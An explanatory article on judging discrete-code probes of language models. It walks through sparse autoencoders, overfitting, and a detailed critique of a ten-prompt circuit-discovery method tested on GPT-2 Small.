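# Telling overfitting from real feature recovery in discrete-code probes of language models

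## Discrete codes, labelled prompts and what recovery means

A discrete-code probe is a method for finding which parts of a language model take part in a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by their internal computations. A researcher records the numbers that the model computes internally on a set of prompts and compresses them into a small set of integers, called codes. The researcher then looks for codes that appear only on prompts where the model shows the behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) applied such a probe to GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and fitted the codes for each task on only ten prompts.

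With only ten prompts, a code may mark the behaviour or something else the prompts happen to share. The survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) warns more generally that many current interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples, and that researchers may be overfitting their interpretations to those inputs.

### Activations, heads and features

GPT-2 Small is a transformer that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one internal place for one input. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and outputs a weighted sum of vectors derived from them. The model adds this output to a running total, the residual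 stream, from which later layers take their input. Because the heads' outputs are added together, a researcher can record each head's contribution separately. Each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads produces a vector of 768 numbers at every position, so a probe that uses only one vector per head for each prompt has to take one position, usually the last, or average over all of them.

A single head rarely accounts for a behaviour. The set of components that produces it, together with the connections between them, is a circuit.

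What a researcher would like to read off an activation is its features: the properties of the input or of the computation that the model itself represents. Most work in this area assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the usual form of the assumption, the superposition hypothesis. It holds that an activation x is a weighted sum of feature directions,

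x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where there are many more directions than x has numbers, but nearly all the weights a are zero on any given input. A vector of 768 numbers could then carry thousands of features, provided that only a few are active at once. For a real language model nobody has the true list of directions to check an answer against, and most of the trouble with judging a probe comes from that.

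### From a vector to an integer

Dictionary learning is the attempt to estimate such a list from activations alone. The commonest tool for it is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into coefficients z₁ to zₘ, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by a learned direction d, a dictionary entry, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ (many versions add a constant vector as well). Training adjusts both halves to make this loss small:

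L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The squared error falls as the reconstruction gets closer to the original. The second term, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total size of the coefficients, so using an entry helps only if it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty is weighted. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the largest few coefficients.

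The usual measure of success is explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the error of always guessing the mean activation. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and guessing the mean gives 0. Neither this measure nor the loss contains the true directions f, so we can only hope that good compression will make the entries d line up with them. For this reason, "dictionary entry" here means something the SAE learned, which may or may not match a feature of the model.

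An SAE gives a list of coefficients, and a discrete-code probe wants one integer. O'Neill and Bui take the index of the largest coefficient and throw the rest away. The alternative is vector quantisation, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, describe as one of the simplest dictionary learning algorithms. Here the researcher learns a codebook, a fixed-size table of vectors e₁ to e_K, and gives each activation (after an encoder has transformed it) the index of the nearest one:

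code = the j for which ‖encoder(x) − eⱼ‖ is smallest.

The integer plays a different role in each of the two routes. In vector quantisation, the decoder receives only the chosen codebook vector, so a good reconstruction is evidence about the codes. The SAE's decoder uses all the coefficients, so high explained variance is evidence about the full set but little evidence about the single integer the probe uses.

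### A toy head

Suppose one head has an SAE with three dictionary entries, and a researcher runs six prompts through the model. Three are positive prompts, on which the model shows the behaviour, and three are negative prompts, which are similar sentences altered so that it should not. In O'Neill and Bui's indirect-object task, for example, a positive prompt reads "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to", and the right next word is "Sam". In the negative version, a third person, Andrej, gives the model, so neither of the first two names is the obvious answer. The coefficients below are invented.

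| Prompt | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive A | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 2 |
| Positive B | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Positive C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Negative A | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Negative B | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Negative C | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

Code 2 is a positive-only code because it appears on at least one positive prompt and on no negative prompt. Code 1 appears on both kinds of prompt, and code 3 appears only on negative ones. O'Neill and Bui score a head by counting its positive-only codes, optionally dividing by the number of different codes it produces across all prompts. Here the count is one, and dividing by three gives a score of one third. A higher score makes a stronger case for including the head in the circuit.

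In positive C, entry 2 is nearly as strong as entry 1, but the integer code doesn't show this. A slightly different dictionary would have given that prompt code 2. The score is also fragile, because one more negative prompt with code 2 would lower it from one third to zero.

### Two steps, one of them with labels

The researcher first learns the codes using a loss that contains no labels. In the second step, the read-out, the researcher uses the labels to score codes or heads and keeps those associated with the behaviour.

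Calling the whole method unsupervised, as the forum post *Can quantised autoencoders find and interpret circuits in language models?* does, is misleading. Its author trained a vector-quantised autoencoder on GPT-2 Small's residual stream, which turned each prompt into 13 integers, one per layer, and then fitted a decision tree to predict from those integers whether a prompt was positive or negative. Learning the codes required no labels, but fitting the tree did, and the tree picked out the codes that mattered. O'Neill and Bui are more explicit, and list the need for hand-made positive and negative prompts among their method's limitations.

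The distinction matters because either step can fail on its own. A dictionary can overfit the few activations it was fitted on, whatever the labels are. Even with a sound dictionary, the read-out can give a spurious result if it searches enough heads and codes to find one that matches the labels by chance.

### Four things a result might mean

When someone reports that a probe "works", they may be making any of four claims:

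1. The codes rebuild activations from prompts that the fit never touched.
2. The codes separate positive from negative prompts that played no part in the fit or in the choice of codes.
3. A new fit, from another random starting point or on fresh data, turns up the same features.
4. The model uses what the codes name to produce the behaviour.

They rise in how much they say about the model, and evidence for one doesn't carry over to the next.

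Reconstruction measures how well a dictionary compresses activations, and a dictionary can score well on it even when most of its directions are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial activations generated from 3,200 directions they had chosen, so the correct answer was known. In the more realistic of their two settings, three of the four SAE designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71 but recovered only 7–9% of the true directions.

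Separating the labels requires only that the activations carry some information that correlates with the labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a small demonstration with BERT, another transformer, whose weights were still random. A simple classifier trained on its activations predicted whether film-review sentences were favourable with better than chance accuracy, measured by cross-validation on sentences the classifier had not trained on. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depended on the words in each sentence, and the words indicate the sentiment. A probe can therefore find information that the network does not use.

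To check whether the same features return in another fit, a researcher has to compare their directions, not their code numbers, because the numbering is arbitrary. Code 2 in one fit may be code 57 in the next. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) train many SAEs that differ only in their random seed. They then count how often a given dictionary entry has a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Counterparts are often missing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the features in one large SAE on the model Llama 3 8B were shared across seeds.

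The newest evidence suggests that doing well on the first two claims doesn't establish this one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on little data with references trained on 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on five million tokens came close to the reference at reconstruction and at picking out known concepts from a single entry. Yet for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features strictly matched the reference at five million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million.

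People usually care most about the claim about use, which counting codes cannot establish. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023), which builds codebooks into the models themselves, treats the link between a code and a concept as a hypothesis until changing the code changes the output as predicted. Even then the inference rests on assumptions, such as that the change did not activate another pathway that is normally idle. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) uses the slogan "Validation is not identification" in arguing that researchers should state such assumptions openly.

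The later of the four claims can hold even when an earlier one fails, though. A dictionary with poor explained variance can still contain the one direction that separates the labels. Gerasimov and colleagues also find that entries that don't reappear individually in another fit tend to span, as a group, a region of activation space that does reappear. Different fits seem to divide the same region differently. A code that disappears in the next fit may therefore have come from something real in the model, though it's a poor candidate for being *the* feature.

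### Overfitting, stable error and recovery

The obvious check on a probe is to try it on new prompts, but the meaning of the result depends on how those prompts differ from the old ones. A toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows why. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

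Overfitting, in the strict sense, means that a pattern holds on the examples used to find it but not on new data from the same source. The toy head shows how easily this can happen. If its six codes stay fixed and the three positive and three negative labels are assigned at random, 14 of the 20 possible assignments give the head at least one positive-only code. Finding such a code on six prompts is therefore almost no evidence that the pattern will hold on new ones. A fresh batch of prompts from the same template would show whether code 2 still appears only on positive prompts.

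A stable but wrong answer passes that test, just as the network passed on new pictures with the old layout. One cause is a confound, some other difference between the two groups of prompts. The negative prompts in the forum post first came from random internet text. A decision tree only two levels deep then classified test prompts with 93% accuracy, but sentences from a template differ from random web text in many ways, any of which could explain that accuracy. The later negatives were sentences of the same kind with three names. These are a much closer match, but a code that only registered the number of names would still separate the two groups perfectly, however many prompts were tested.

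The other cause is a badly chosen dictionary, which may have the wrong size or sparsity, or a design that settles on the wrong directions. In the simpler of Korznikov and colleagues' two artificial settings, the SAEs had exactly the right number of entries and the right sparsity. One popular design still came close to only 3 of the 3,200 true directions, with an explained variance of about 0.67, and its user could not have detected the failure from the reconstruction. More data of the same kind fixes overfitting, but there's no reason to expect it to fix either of these problems.

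Real recovery means that the code tracks something the model represents and uses. That relationship should hold on new prompts from the same source, and also on prompts that keep the behaviour but break the confound. In the stars-and-moons example, Geirhos and colleagues could call shape the right answer because they wanted the network to learn shape. For a probe, the right answer is whatever the model actually does, sensible or not. If GPT-2 Small solved the indirect-object task by a crude count of names, the code should track that count rather than the researcher's idea of grammar.

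## A worked case: finding circuit heads in GPT-2 Small from ten prompts

When O'Neill and Bui posted their preprint in May 2024, researchers could already find circuits automatically, but slowly. The best-known method was ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts at the model's output and works backwards through the connections between components. At each connection, it swaps in the activation that the model computes on a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. This swap is a form of ablation, which means removing or replacing part of an activation to see how the output changes. Large ACDC runs on GPT-2 Small sometimes took hours.

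O'Neill and Bui replaced all these ablations with a count of codes. Their pipeline usually takes less than 15 seconds because it doesn't use the model's predictions. They hypothesise that a head involved in a behaviour will produce different outputs on positive and negative prompts, and that a compressed version of those outputs must reflect the difference.

### Three behaviours with known circuits

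They tested the method on three behaviours whose circuits other researchers had already worked out by hand. For each behaviour, they assembled 250 positive and 250 negative prompts, all with the same number of tokens.

The indirect-object task uses the names Elon and Sam, and its negative version adds Andrej as the giver. The accepted circuit for this task contains 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads.

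In the greater-than task, a positive prompt is "The AI war lasted from 2024 to 20", and any two-digit number above 24 is a correct continuation. The negative version ends in "19", so any two-digit continuation gives an end year before the start year. The accepted circuit has nine attention heads. It also includes several feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and which the probe doesn't examine.

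In the docstring task, a positive prompt is Python code that defines a function `old(self, page, names, size)`, documents `page` and `names`, and stops where the next argument name belongs. The right answer is `size`. The negative version documents `image` and `update`, which are not arguments of the function, so the pattern does not indicate what comes next.

One caption in the preprint wrongly places all three tasks in GPT-2 Small. The docstring circuit comes from a four-layer, attention-only transformer, as Conmy and colleagues explain. The docstring scores are therefore evidence about the method on a second, smaller model, and the arithmetic below applies only to the other two tasks.

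### From ten prompts to a dictionary

The pipeline first records the output of every head at every token, then averages over the tokens to get one vector of 768 numbers per head for each prompt. The average doesn't show how a head's output varied from token to token. In a 15-token prompt, anything a head does only at the last token has a weight of one fifteenth in the average.

O'Neill and Bui then draw ten prompts at random, five positive and five negative, and fit an SAE to them. Ten prompts times 144 heads gives 1,440 vectors. All the heads share one dictionary of 200 entries, so there are about seven vectors for each entry. But each head supplies only ten vectors, one per prompt, and any of the 200 entries could describe them. For any one head, nearly all the data that shapes the dictionary comes from the other 143. The 1,440 vectors also all come from the same ten sentences, which share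 a template.

A dictionary of 200 entries is also small for vectors of 768 numbers. Most SAE research learns more entries than the vector has numbers. O'Neill and Bui treat the problem as one of compression. They suspect that a small dictionary helps separate the computation specific to the behaviour from what the two kinds of prompt have in common. For their main results they set the sparsity penalty λ to 0.02.

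After fitting the dictionary, O'Neill and Bui run all 500 prompts through the encoder and keep the index of the strongest entry for each head on each prompt. This gives 72,000 codes, 500 per head. The ten prompts the method is known for needing are the number used to fit the dictionary, while the read-out in the main runs uses all 500. O'Neill and Bui report that ten prompts are also enough for the read-out on the indirect-object and docstring tasks, but that greater-than needs the full set, which they attribute to the large number of possible two-digit years.

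### From codes to a list of heads

Let P_h be the set of codes that head h produces on positive prompts, and N_h the set that it produces on negative prompts. The head's score is

u_h = |P_h \ N_h| / |P_h ∪ N_h|

This is the toy head's score in symbols. The score is the number of codes that appear only on positive examples, optionally divided by the number of distinct codes. The reason to divide is that a head with varied outputs will produce many codes of every kind, even if it has nothing to do with the task. In practice, dividing made little difference. Results got slightly worse on two tasks and slightly better on greater-than.

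A softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

s_h = exp(u_h) / (exp(u_1) + exp(u_2) + … + exp(u_144))

The predicted circuit contains every head with s_h above a threshold θ. The softmax doesn't change the order of the heads, so removing it wouldn't affect any measure that depends only on that order, but it matters when choosing θ.

The method also has an edge-level version. For each pair of heads, it counts the code combinations that occur on positive prompts and never on negative ones. It ranks the pairs by this count, keeps the top k, and scores each head by how often it appears among them. The name is a little misleading, since the result is still a list of heads and doesn't identify which connections between them matter.

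### What the thresholds amount to

O'Neill and Bui report that the values of θ that worked best were 6.26 × 10⁻¹⁶ for indirect objects, 1.71 × 10⁻¹⁵ for greater-than and 1.12 × 10⁻⁷ for docstring. These thresholds must come from raw counts. If the scores had been divided as in the formula, every u_h would lie between 0 and 1, so none of the 144 heads could have a softmax value below about 0.0026, and all three thresholds would include every head.

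With raw counts they are easy to read. Suppose one head has clearly more positive-only codes than any other. Its term dominates the sum in the softmax, and for every other head

s_h ≈ exp(u_h − u_max),

where u_max is the count of the top head. Taking natural logarithms of the three thresholds gives −35.007, −34.002 and −16.005. These are very close to whole numbers, as they should be if one head dominates and the threshold sits at the score of some other head. The rule for the indirect-object task then amounts to "include every head that is no more than about 35 codes behind the leader". For greater-than the gap is 34 codes, and for docstring it is 16.

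O'Neill and Bui note that the best threshold is about the same for the two GPT-2 Small tasks and suggest that it might suit any circuit. That seems optimistic, because the gap depends on how many codes the leading head has, which depends on the number of prompts and the size of the dictionary. If the leading head had five more codes in another run and nothing else changed, the cut-off would rise by five for every other head. A researcher with a new task would do better to choose a cut-off by looking at the raw counts.

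Since a count can't be negative, the gap implies that the leading head on the indirect-object task has at least 35 positive-only codes. The head produces only 250 codes in total on positive prompts, so its positive-only codes cover at most about seven prompts each on average. A single code that appeared whenever the model did the task would cover far more. A head scores highly when it produces many different codes on positive prompts and those codes happen not to recur on negative ones. A code that occurs on only one prompt has an even chance of being positive-only by luck. O'Neill and Bui suspect a similar mechanism, in which the SAE assigns many codes to active heads.

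The ten fitted prompts also cannot account for such a count. Only five of them are positive, so they can give a head at most five positive-only codes. The rest must come from prompts the dictionary was not fitted on.

### How well the ranking matches the known circuits

To avoid depending on one threshold, O'Neill and Bui measure success mainly by ROC AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen head from the accepted circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen head from outside it; chance gives 0.5. On the indirect-object task there are 26 × 118 = 3,068 such pairs. The probe's AUC of 0.853 means it scores the circuit head higher in about 2,620 of them.

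The table compares the probe with ACDC and two other methods. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that switches components off while preserving the model's output. Head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate how sensitive the output is to each head. All three methods measure how far the output has changed, using either a task-specific metric, such as the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names, or KL divergence, which compares the full probability distributions over the next token. The figures for all three come from the version of Conmy and colleagues' experiments that takes replacement activations from corrupted prompts.

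| Method (scoring individual components) | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code probe, same settings for every task | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.915 |
| Code probe, settings tuned for each task | 0.854 | 0.821 | 0.945 |
| ACDC, task-specific metric | 0.777 | 0.766 | 0.938 |
| ACDC, KL divergence | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.950 |
| Subnetwork probing, task-specific metric | 0.797 | 0.811 | 0.941 |
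| Subnetwork probing, KL divergence | 0.842 | 0.827 | 0.928 |
| Head importance, task-specific metric | 0.728 | 0.631 | 0.889 |
| Head importance, KL divergence | 0.668 | 0.642 | 0.881 |

These are good results for a method that takes seconds and runs no ablations, but they don't support the preprint's claim to beat the earlier methods. With fixed settings, the probe beats them on both GPT-2 Small tasks when they use the task-specific metric, but it loses to ACDC on all three tasks when ACDC uses KL divergence. O'Neill and Bui put only the task-specific figures in their table, reasoning that a single label per prompt is closer to the information their own method gets. Their main chart averages the two metrics, which lowers ACDC's scores to about 0.83, 0.83 and 0.94. But anyone running ACDC can choose KL divergence, which Conmy and colleagues recommend as the least flawed metric they tried.

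Some of the differences are also small relative to the noise. On the greater-than task, the probe's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.058 between runs, while its lead over subnetwork probing with the task-specific metric was 0.021. With only nine heads in the accepted circuit, each accounts for a ninth of the score. The methods also may not be ranking the same candidates, since Conmy and colleagues include feed-forward layers and split each head into three parts, whereas the probe ranks only whole heads.

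The edge-level version with fixed settings scores 0.840 on indirect objects, 0.856 on greater-than and 0.914 on docstring. These scores are close to those from single heads, so the extra work of pairing heads brings little benefit here.

The preprint also tests a simpler baseline that deserves more attention than it gets. O'Neill and Bui subtracted each head's average output on negative prompts from its average output on positive prompts, and scored the head by the length of the difference vector. This needs no dictionary and no codes. With ten prompts it did worse than the probe, and they conclude that the SAE captures something the raw activations don't. But the probe in their main runs counts codes on 500 prompts. When they gave the baseline about 500 examples, its AUC rose to between 0.80 and 0.85 on both GPT-2 Small tasks, roughly matching the probe, so most of the signal in GPT-2 Small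 seems to be available without an SAE. On docstring, more examples made the baseline worse, so the codes may have a real advantage there.

A method can also have a high AUC and still select many heads outside the accepted circuit. To get a definite list of heads, O'Neill and Bui choose the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances precision and recall. The resulting indirect-object circuit has 40 heads and the accepted one has 26, so at least 14 of the 40 are extra. For greater-than, they select 29 heads and the accepted circuit has nine, so at least 20 are extra. They note that several of the extra heads are in the last two layers, where earlier work attributed the computation to feed-forward layers, and leave open whether these heads contribute to the task.

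Extra heads are not necessarily errors, because people worked out the accepted circuits by hand. Conmy and colleagues warn that these circuits probably include some unnecessary connections and miss some important ones. They found that two of the heads listed in the docstring circuit were not relevant to the prompts in question. The code probe leaves out the same two heads, which is evidence in its favour, even though the omission lowers its score against the official list.

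The probe's most interesting success is finding two of the "negative name movers", heads in the indirect-object circuit that lower the model's score for the correct name. This makes sense because a count of codes doesn't depend on whether a head helps or hurts. ACDC recovers these heads only at a very low threshold, where it also includes many heads from outside the accepted circuit. But the probe's 40-head circuit includes plenty of outside heads too, so the comparison is less one-sided than it looks.

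### Which data did which job

The pipeline uses its prompts, and the accepted circuits, more than once:

| Data | What it decided |
|---|---|
| 10 prompts | The entries of the dictionary |
| The other 490 prompts | When to stop training, according to the main text |
| All 500 prompts, with their labels | How many positive-only codes each head has |
| The accepted circuit for each task | The tuned dictionary size and sparsity penalty, the best threshold, and the final AUC |

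O'Neill and Bui rank the heads by a count that uses the 490 prompts in their evaluation set, along with the prompts' labels. The prompts are therefore not held-out data, and the published AUC doesn't show how well the ranking would hold up on new prompts. The prompts may also have influenced the dictionary, since the main text says that training continued until the SAE converged on this set. But the appendix gives a fixed 500 epochs (passes through the training data), in which case the prompts might not have influenced it at all.

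The tuned results depended even more on the accepted circuits. An automatic search tried dictionaries of 128 to 2,048 entries and sparsity penalties from 0.01 to 0.1, and selected the combination with the highest AUC against the accepted circuit, which is the same AUC reported in the "tuned" row. The search trained 100 SAEs for each of the GPT-2 Small tasks and 200 for docstring. The selected dictionaries had 379 entries for indirect objects, 246 for greater-than and 270 for docstring.

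The row with the same settings for every task is fairer to quote. On indirect objects, its score is almost identical to the tuned one, so tuning can't have inflated that score by much. On docstring, the AUC drops from 0.945 to 0.915, which moves the probe from just ahead of subnetwork probing and ACDC with the task-specific metric to just behind them.

Even the fixed settings depend partly on the known circuits. O'Neill and Bui compared many variants of the method by their AUC on these same three tasks, including different kinds of negative prompt, a softmax within each layer instead of across all heads, and different values of k. They also settled on ten training prompts because AUC on the GPT-2 Small tasks fell when they trained the SAE on more. Someone who applies the method to a behaviour with an unknown circuit can't compute an AUC, so they have to trust that these choices still work.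 Testing on a fourth task with a known circuit, unused until every choice was final, would have better shown how the probe performs in that situation.

### Use since 2024

The method has been cited but, as far as the published record shows, not independently replicated. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which appeared this October, both cite the preprint. The most similar recent work is *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads: Co-activation Proposes, Ablation Disposes* (2026). Like the edge-level version of the method, it starts from heads that are active together, but it treats the resulting groups only as candidates and tests them by ablation.

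Anyone repeating the original experiment will have to settle several details that the preprint leaves unclear. Besides the two accounts of when training stops, it gives λ as 0.02 in one place and "typically about 0.01" in another. For the edge-level version, k is half of the total in the main text and a quarter in the caption to the results. The division by the number of different codes is optional in the formula, and the thresholds show that at least some of the reported results omit it. O'Neill and Bui promised to release their code once the paper was accepted. Until someone reruns the method, it is sensible to report results with and without the division, and for more than one draw of ten prompts.

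## Where overfitting can enter when codes are learned without labels

The ten-prompt probe grew out of an earlier experiment, which O'Neill described in 2024 in *Can quantised autoencoders find and interpret circuits in language models?* on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers. One commenter noticed the very high accuracy but could not tell whether it was good without knowing what a naive baseline or an SAE would score. The commenter also asked for an out-of-distribution test, with prompts of a different kind from the training prompts, because a score of 100% suggested that the test prompts lay entirely within the training distribution.

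O'Neill's reply was the first to use the word "overfitting", and he objected to it because the quantised autoencoder is "essentially fully unsupervised". He argued that as long as training and evaluation error are similar, the decision tree just selects codes that distinguish positive from negative prompts, and it is a bonus if those codes also lead to the right circuit. The commenter conceded that this was technically not overfitting to the problem being studied, but argued that the result didn't measure generalisation because the training and evaluation prompts were so alike and other problems so different. The commenter added that all papers currently make this mistake.

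The autoencoder was trained without labels, so it can't have fitted its codes to them. It reconstructed activations from 200 held-out prompts about as well as those from the 800 training prompts. Neither the autoencoder nor the tree had access to the published circuit, so a match with that circuit is independent evidence of a kind that is not available for most unsupervised methods.

The commenter's view has some support, since SAEs can fail after much smaller changes than a change of task. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) cites a finding by Anders and Bloom that SAE features trained on texts of one length did not generalise to activations from longer texts. As for the question about a naive baseline, a simple classifier on the raw activations would probably have done about as well as the codes in the first version of O'Neill's experiment, where the negative prompts were random web text. In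 his post, he plotted the raw final-layer activations along their directions of greatest variation, and the positive and negative prompts fell on either side of a straight line.

The two were partly talking past each other, because overfitting can enter such a probe at four points:

- The dictionary can memorise the activations it trains on.
- The read-out can search so many codes and heads that some match the labels by luck.
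- The researcher can tune settings and thresholds on the known answer.
- The researcher can redesign the prompts until the result looks right.

Comparing training with evaluation error is a good test for memorisation. It gets steadily less useful further down the list.

### Memorised activations

An autoencoder memorises when it stores its training examples instead of the features that make them up. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained a network small enough to watch this happen. Each artificial input x had 10,000 features, and each feature had a one in a thousand chance of being active, so a typical input contained about ten. The network squeezed x into just two numbers and then tried to rebuild it:

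h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Because h has only two numbers, the researchers could draw it as a point on a plane.

When Henighan and colleagues trained the network on few examples, the directions it gave to the features (the columns of W) had no clear pattern, but the points h for the training examples lay at the corners of a regular polygon, one example per corner. The network represented each example as if it were a feature, which they call a "single data point feature". When they trained it on many examples, five of the 10,000 real features formed a pentagon, and the network largely did not represent the rest.

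They measured the change with a quantity called dimensionality. For training example i it is

Dᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²,

where ĥᵢ is hᵢ scaled to length one and the sum runs over all the training examples. It estimates how much of the available space an example has to itself. If T examples share the plane as a regular polygon, each one gets 2/T. The same formula, applied to the columns of W, gives the dimensionality of a feature. With small datasets the examples had the 2/T that a polygon predicts and the features had almost nothing. With large datasets five features had large values and everything else had small ones.

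In between, adding data at first made the network worse. Its error on new data rose before it fell, a pattern known as double descent. Two outside researchers replicated the main result in comments published with the paper. One of them, Adam Jermyn, found the same three regimes at rather different dataset sizes. He read the original as showing that the middle regime began at about 700 examples and the general features appeared at 5,000, while he got 100 and 20,000. Neither side could explain the difference.

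Jermyn also found that the amount of data needed for general features to appear depended on how rare the features were, but not on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. General features appeared once the dataset contained each feature roughly ten times. That number may not hold elsewhere, since the curves lined up less well in networks with more hidden dimensions. It still suggests that ten prompts are very little data, because a feature present in a head's vector for every positive prompt would appear in only five of that head's ten training vectors.

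A larger dataset doesn't always help, either. Jermyn trained the network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times, and the network stored the repeated example in place of one of the five features it would otherwise have learned. Prompts made from a template share most of their words, so 800 of them may contain much less information than 800 independent examples.

Later research has found the same shift from memorising to generalising in other kinds of model, though none of it settles the matter for SAEs on language models. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025) studied diffusion models, which generate data such as images by removing noise step by step. It trained separate models at roughly 40 sizes of each dataset and found the sizes at which memorisation began to drop and then levelled off. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) found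 that the training time before memorisation sets in grows in direct proportion to the size of the dataset and is shorter for larger models. Making many passes through few examples is therefore risky, and the preprint's appendix describes 500 passes through ten prompts.

For linear generative models there is even a formula. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) measures memorisation as the overlap m between what the model generates and the closest training example, with 1 as a perfect copy. A single training example gives m = 1. For n examples in very high dimension,

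m ≈ √(2 log n / (n(1 + σ²))),

where σ² is the strength of regularisation. Without regularisation this gives 0.68 for ten examples, 0.30 for a hundred and 0.12 for a thousand. The formula assumes that n is large, so the value for ten is only rough.

The variety of the training examples matters as well as their number. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) studies networks that learn modular addition (addition on a clock face with M hours). There are M² possible sums, but a network needs only on the order of M log M of them to learn features that work for the rest, with a sharp boundary between too few and enough. But if all the training sums have the same answer, memorising can be the only solution available.

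An SAE has a sparsity penalty, which might seem to protect against all this, but it doesn't. O'Neill and Bui fix every dictionary entry at length one. Leaving aside the constant vector, the triangle inequality then gives

|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ| ≥ ‖x̂‖,

so the penalty can never fall below λ times the length of the reconstruction. An entry that points straight at a training example reaches this minimum with a single coefficient. If the dictionary has an entry to spare for every example, and the encoder can switch on the right one, then memorising all of them gives the lowest loss possible.

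The quantised autoencoder in the forum post had no such room to memorise its training data. Its final version had 32 codes for 20,800 training vectors (26 components on each of 800 prompts), an average of 650 vectors per code. O'Neill reports that training and evaluation loss followed each other closely. His reply therefore holds for memorisation in his own experiment.

Whether the ten-prompt probe overfits is less clear. Its 200 entries can't store 1,440 vectors separately, but that may not be necessary if most heads produce nearly the same output on ten sentences from one template. In that case, 144 entries could hold a typical output for each head, leaving 56 for the heads that vary. This is a guess, but it would fit the odd result that the AUC on both GPT-2 Small tasks falls when the SAE trains on more prompts. More data ought to help a dictionary of general features. O'Neill's own test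 would be to compare the reconstruction error on the ten fitted prompts with the error on the other 490.

Passing the test would not rule out some memorising, because the errors can match even when it occurs. In *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (2021), a small autoencoder learned to rebuild points on a circle, except in a short stretch where it had to break the circle. It memorised 12 training points but could not memorise 20 until the researchers changed a setting of its activation function. It then rebuilt all 20 perfectly and a larger test set accurately, with the break falling between two training points.

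Good reconstruction also doesn't identify the features, as the tests on artificial activations showed. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the data grows without limit, an SAE trained on a random fraction of it ends up with the same features as one trained on all of it, provided that four conditions hold. Both runs must have the same objective, the average loss on each sample must approach the loss on the whole population, training must find the minimum, and all the minima must share one set of features. Similar training and evaluation errors are evidence for the condition about average loss, but they don't show whether a different set of features would have done equally well.

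### Lucky codes in the read-out

The reconstruction error is computed without labels, so it can't reveal a mistake in how the researcher uses them. O'Neill describes the read-out as simply looking for codes that distinguish positive from negative prompts, and a code can do that by chance.

His decision tree had some protection against overfitting, since he reports its accuracy on test prompts. A tree that matched the labels only by luck would score about 50% on them, and his trees scored between 93% and 100% in the first version of the experiment. Counting positive-only codes lacks this protection, because O'Neill and Bui count them on all 500 prompts and don't test the chosen codes on new ones.

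How many positive-only codes should a head have if it carries no signal at all? Take 250 positive and 250 negative prompts and suppose the labels have nothing to do with the head's codes. A code that appears on k prompts is positive-only if all k happen to be positive, and the probability of that is

P(k) = 250/500 × 249/499 × 248/498 × … (k factors).

Rare codes are often positive-only by chance, but common ones hardly ever are. The probability is 0.5 for a code that appears once, 0.2495 for one that appears twice, 0.124 for three times, and 0.0009 for ten times.

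A hypothetical head produces one code on most prompts and various rare codes on the others, independently of the label.

| Prompts on which the code appears | Number of such codes | Chance that each is positive-only | Expected positive-only codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.2495 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.124 | 0.6 |
| 435 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **46** | | **18.1** |

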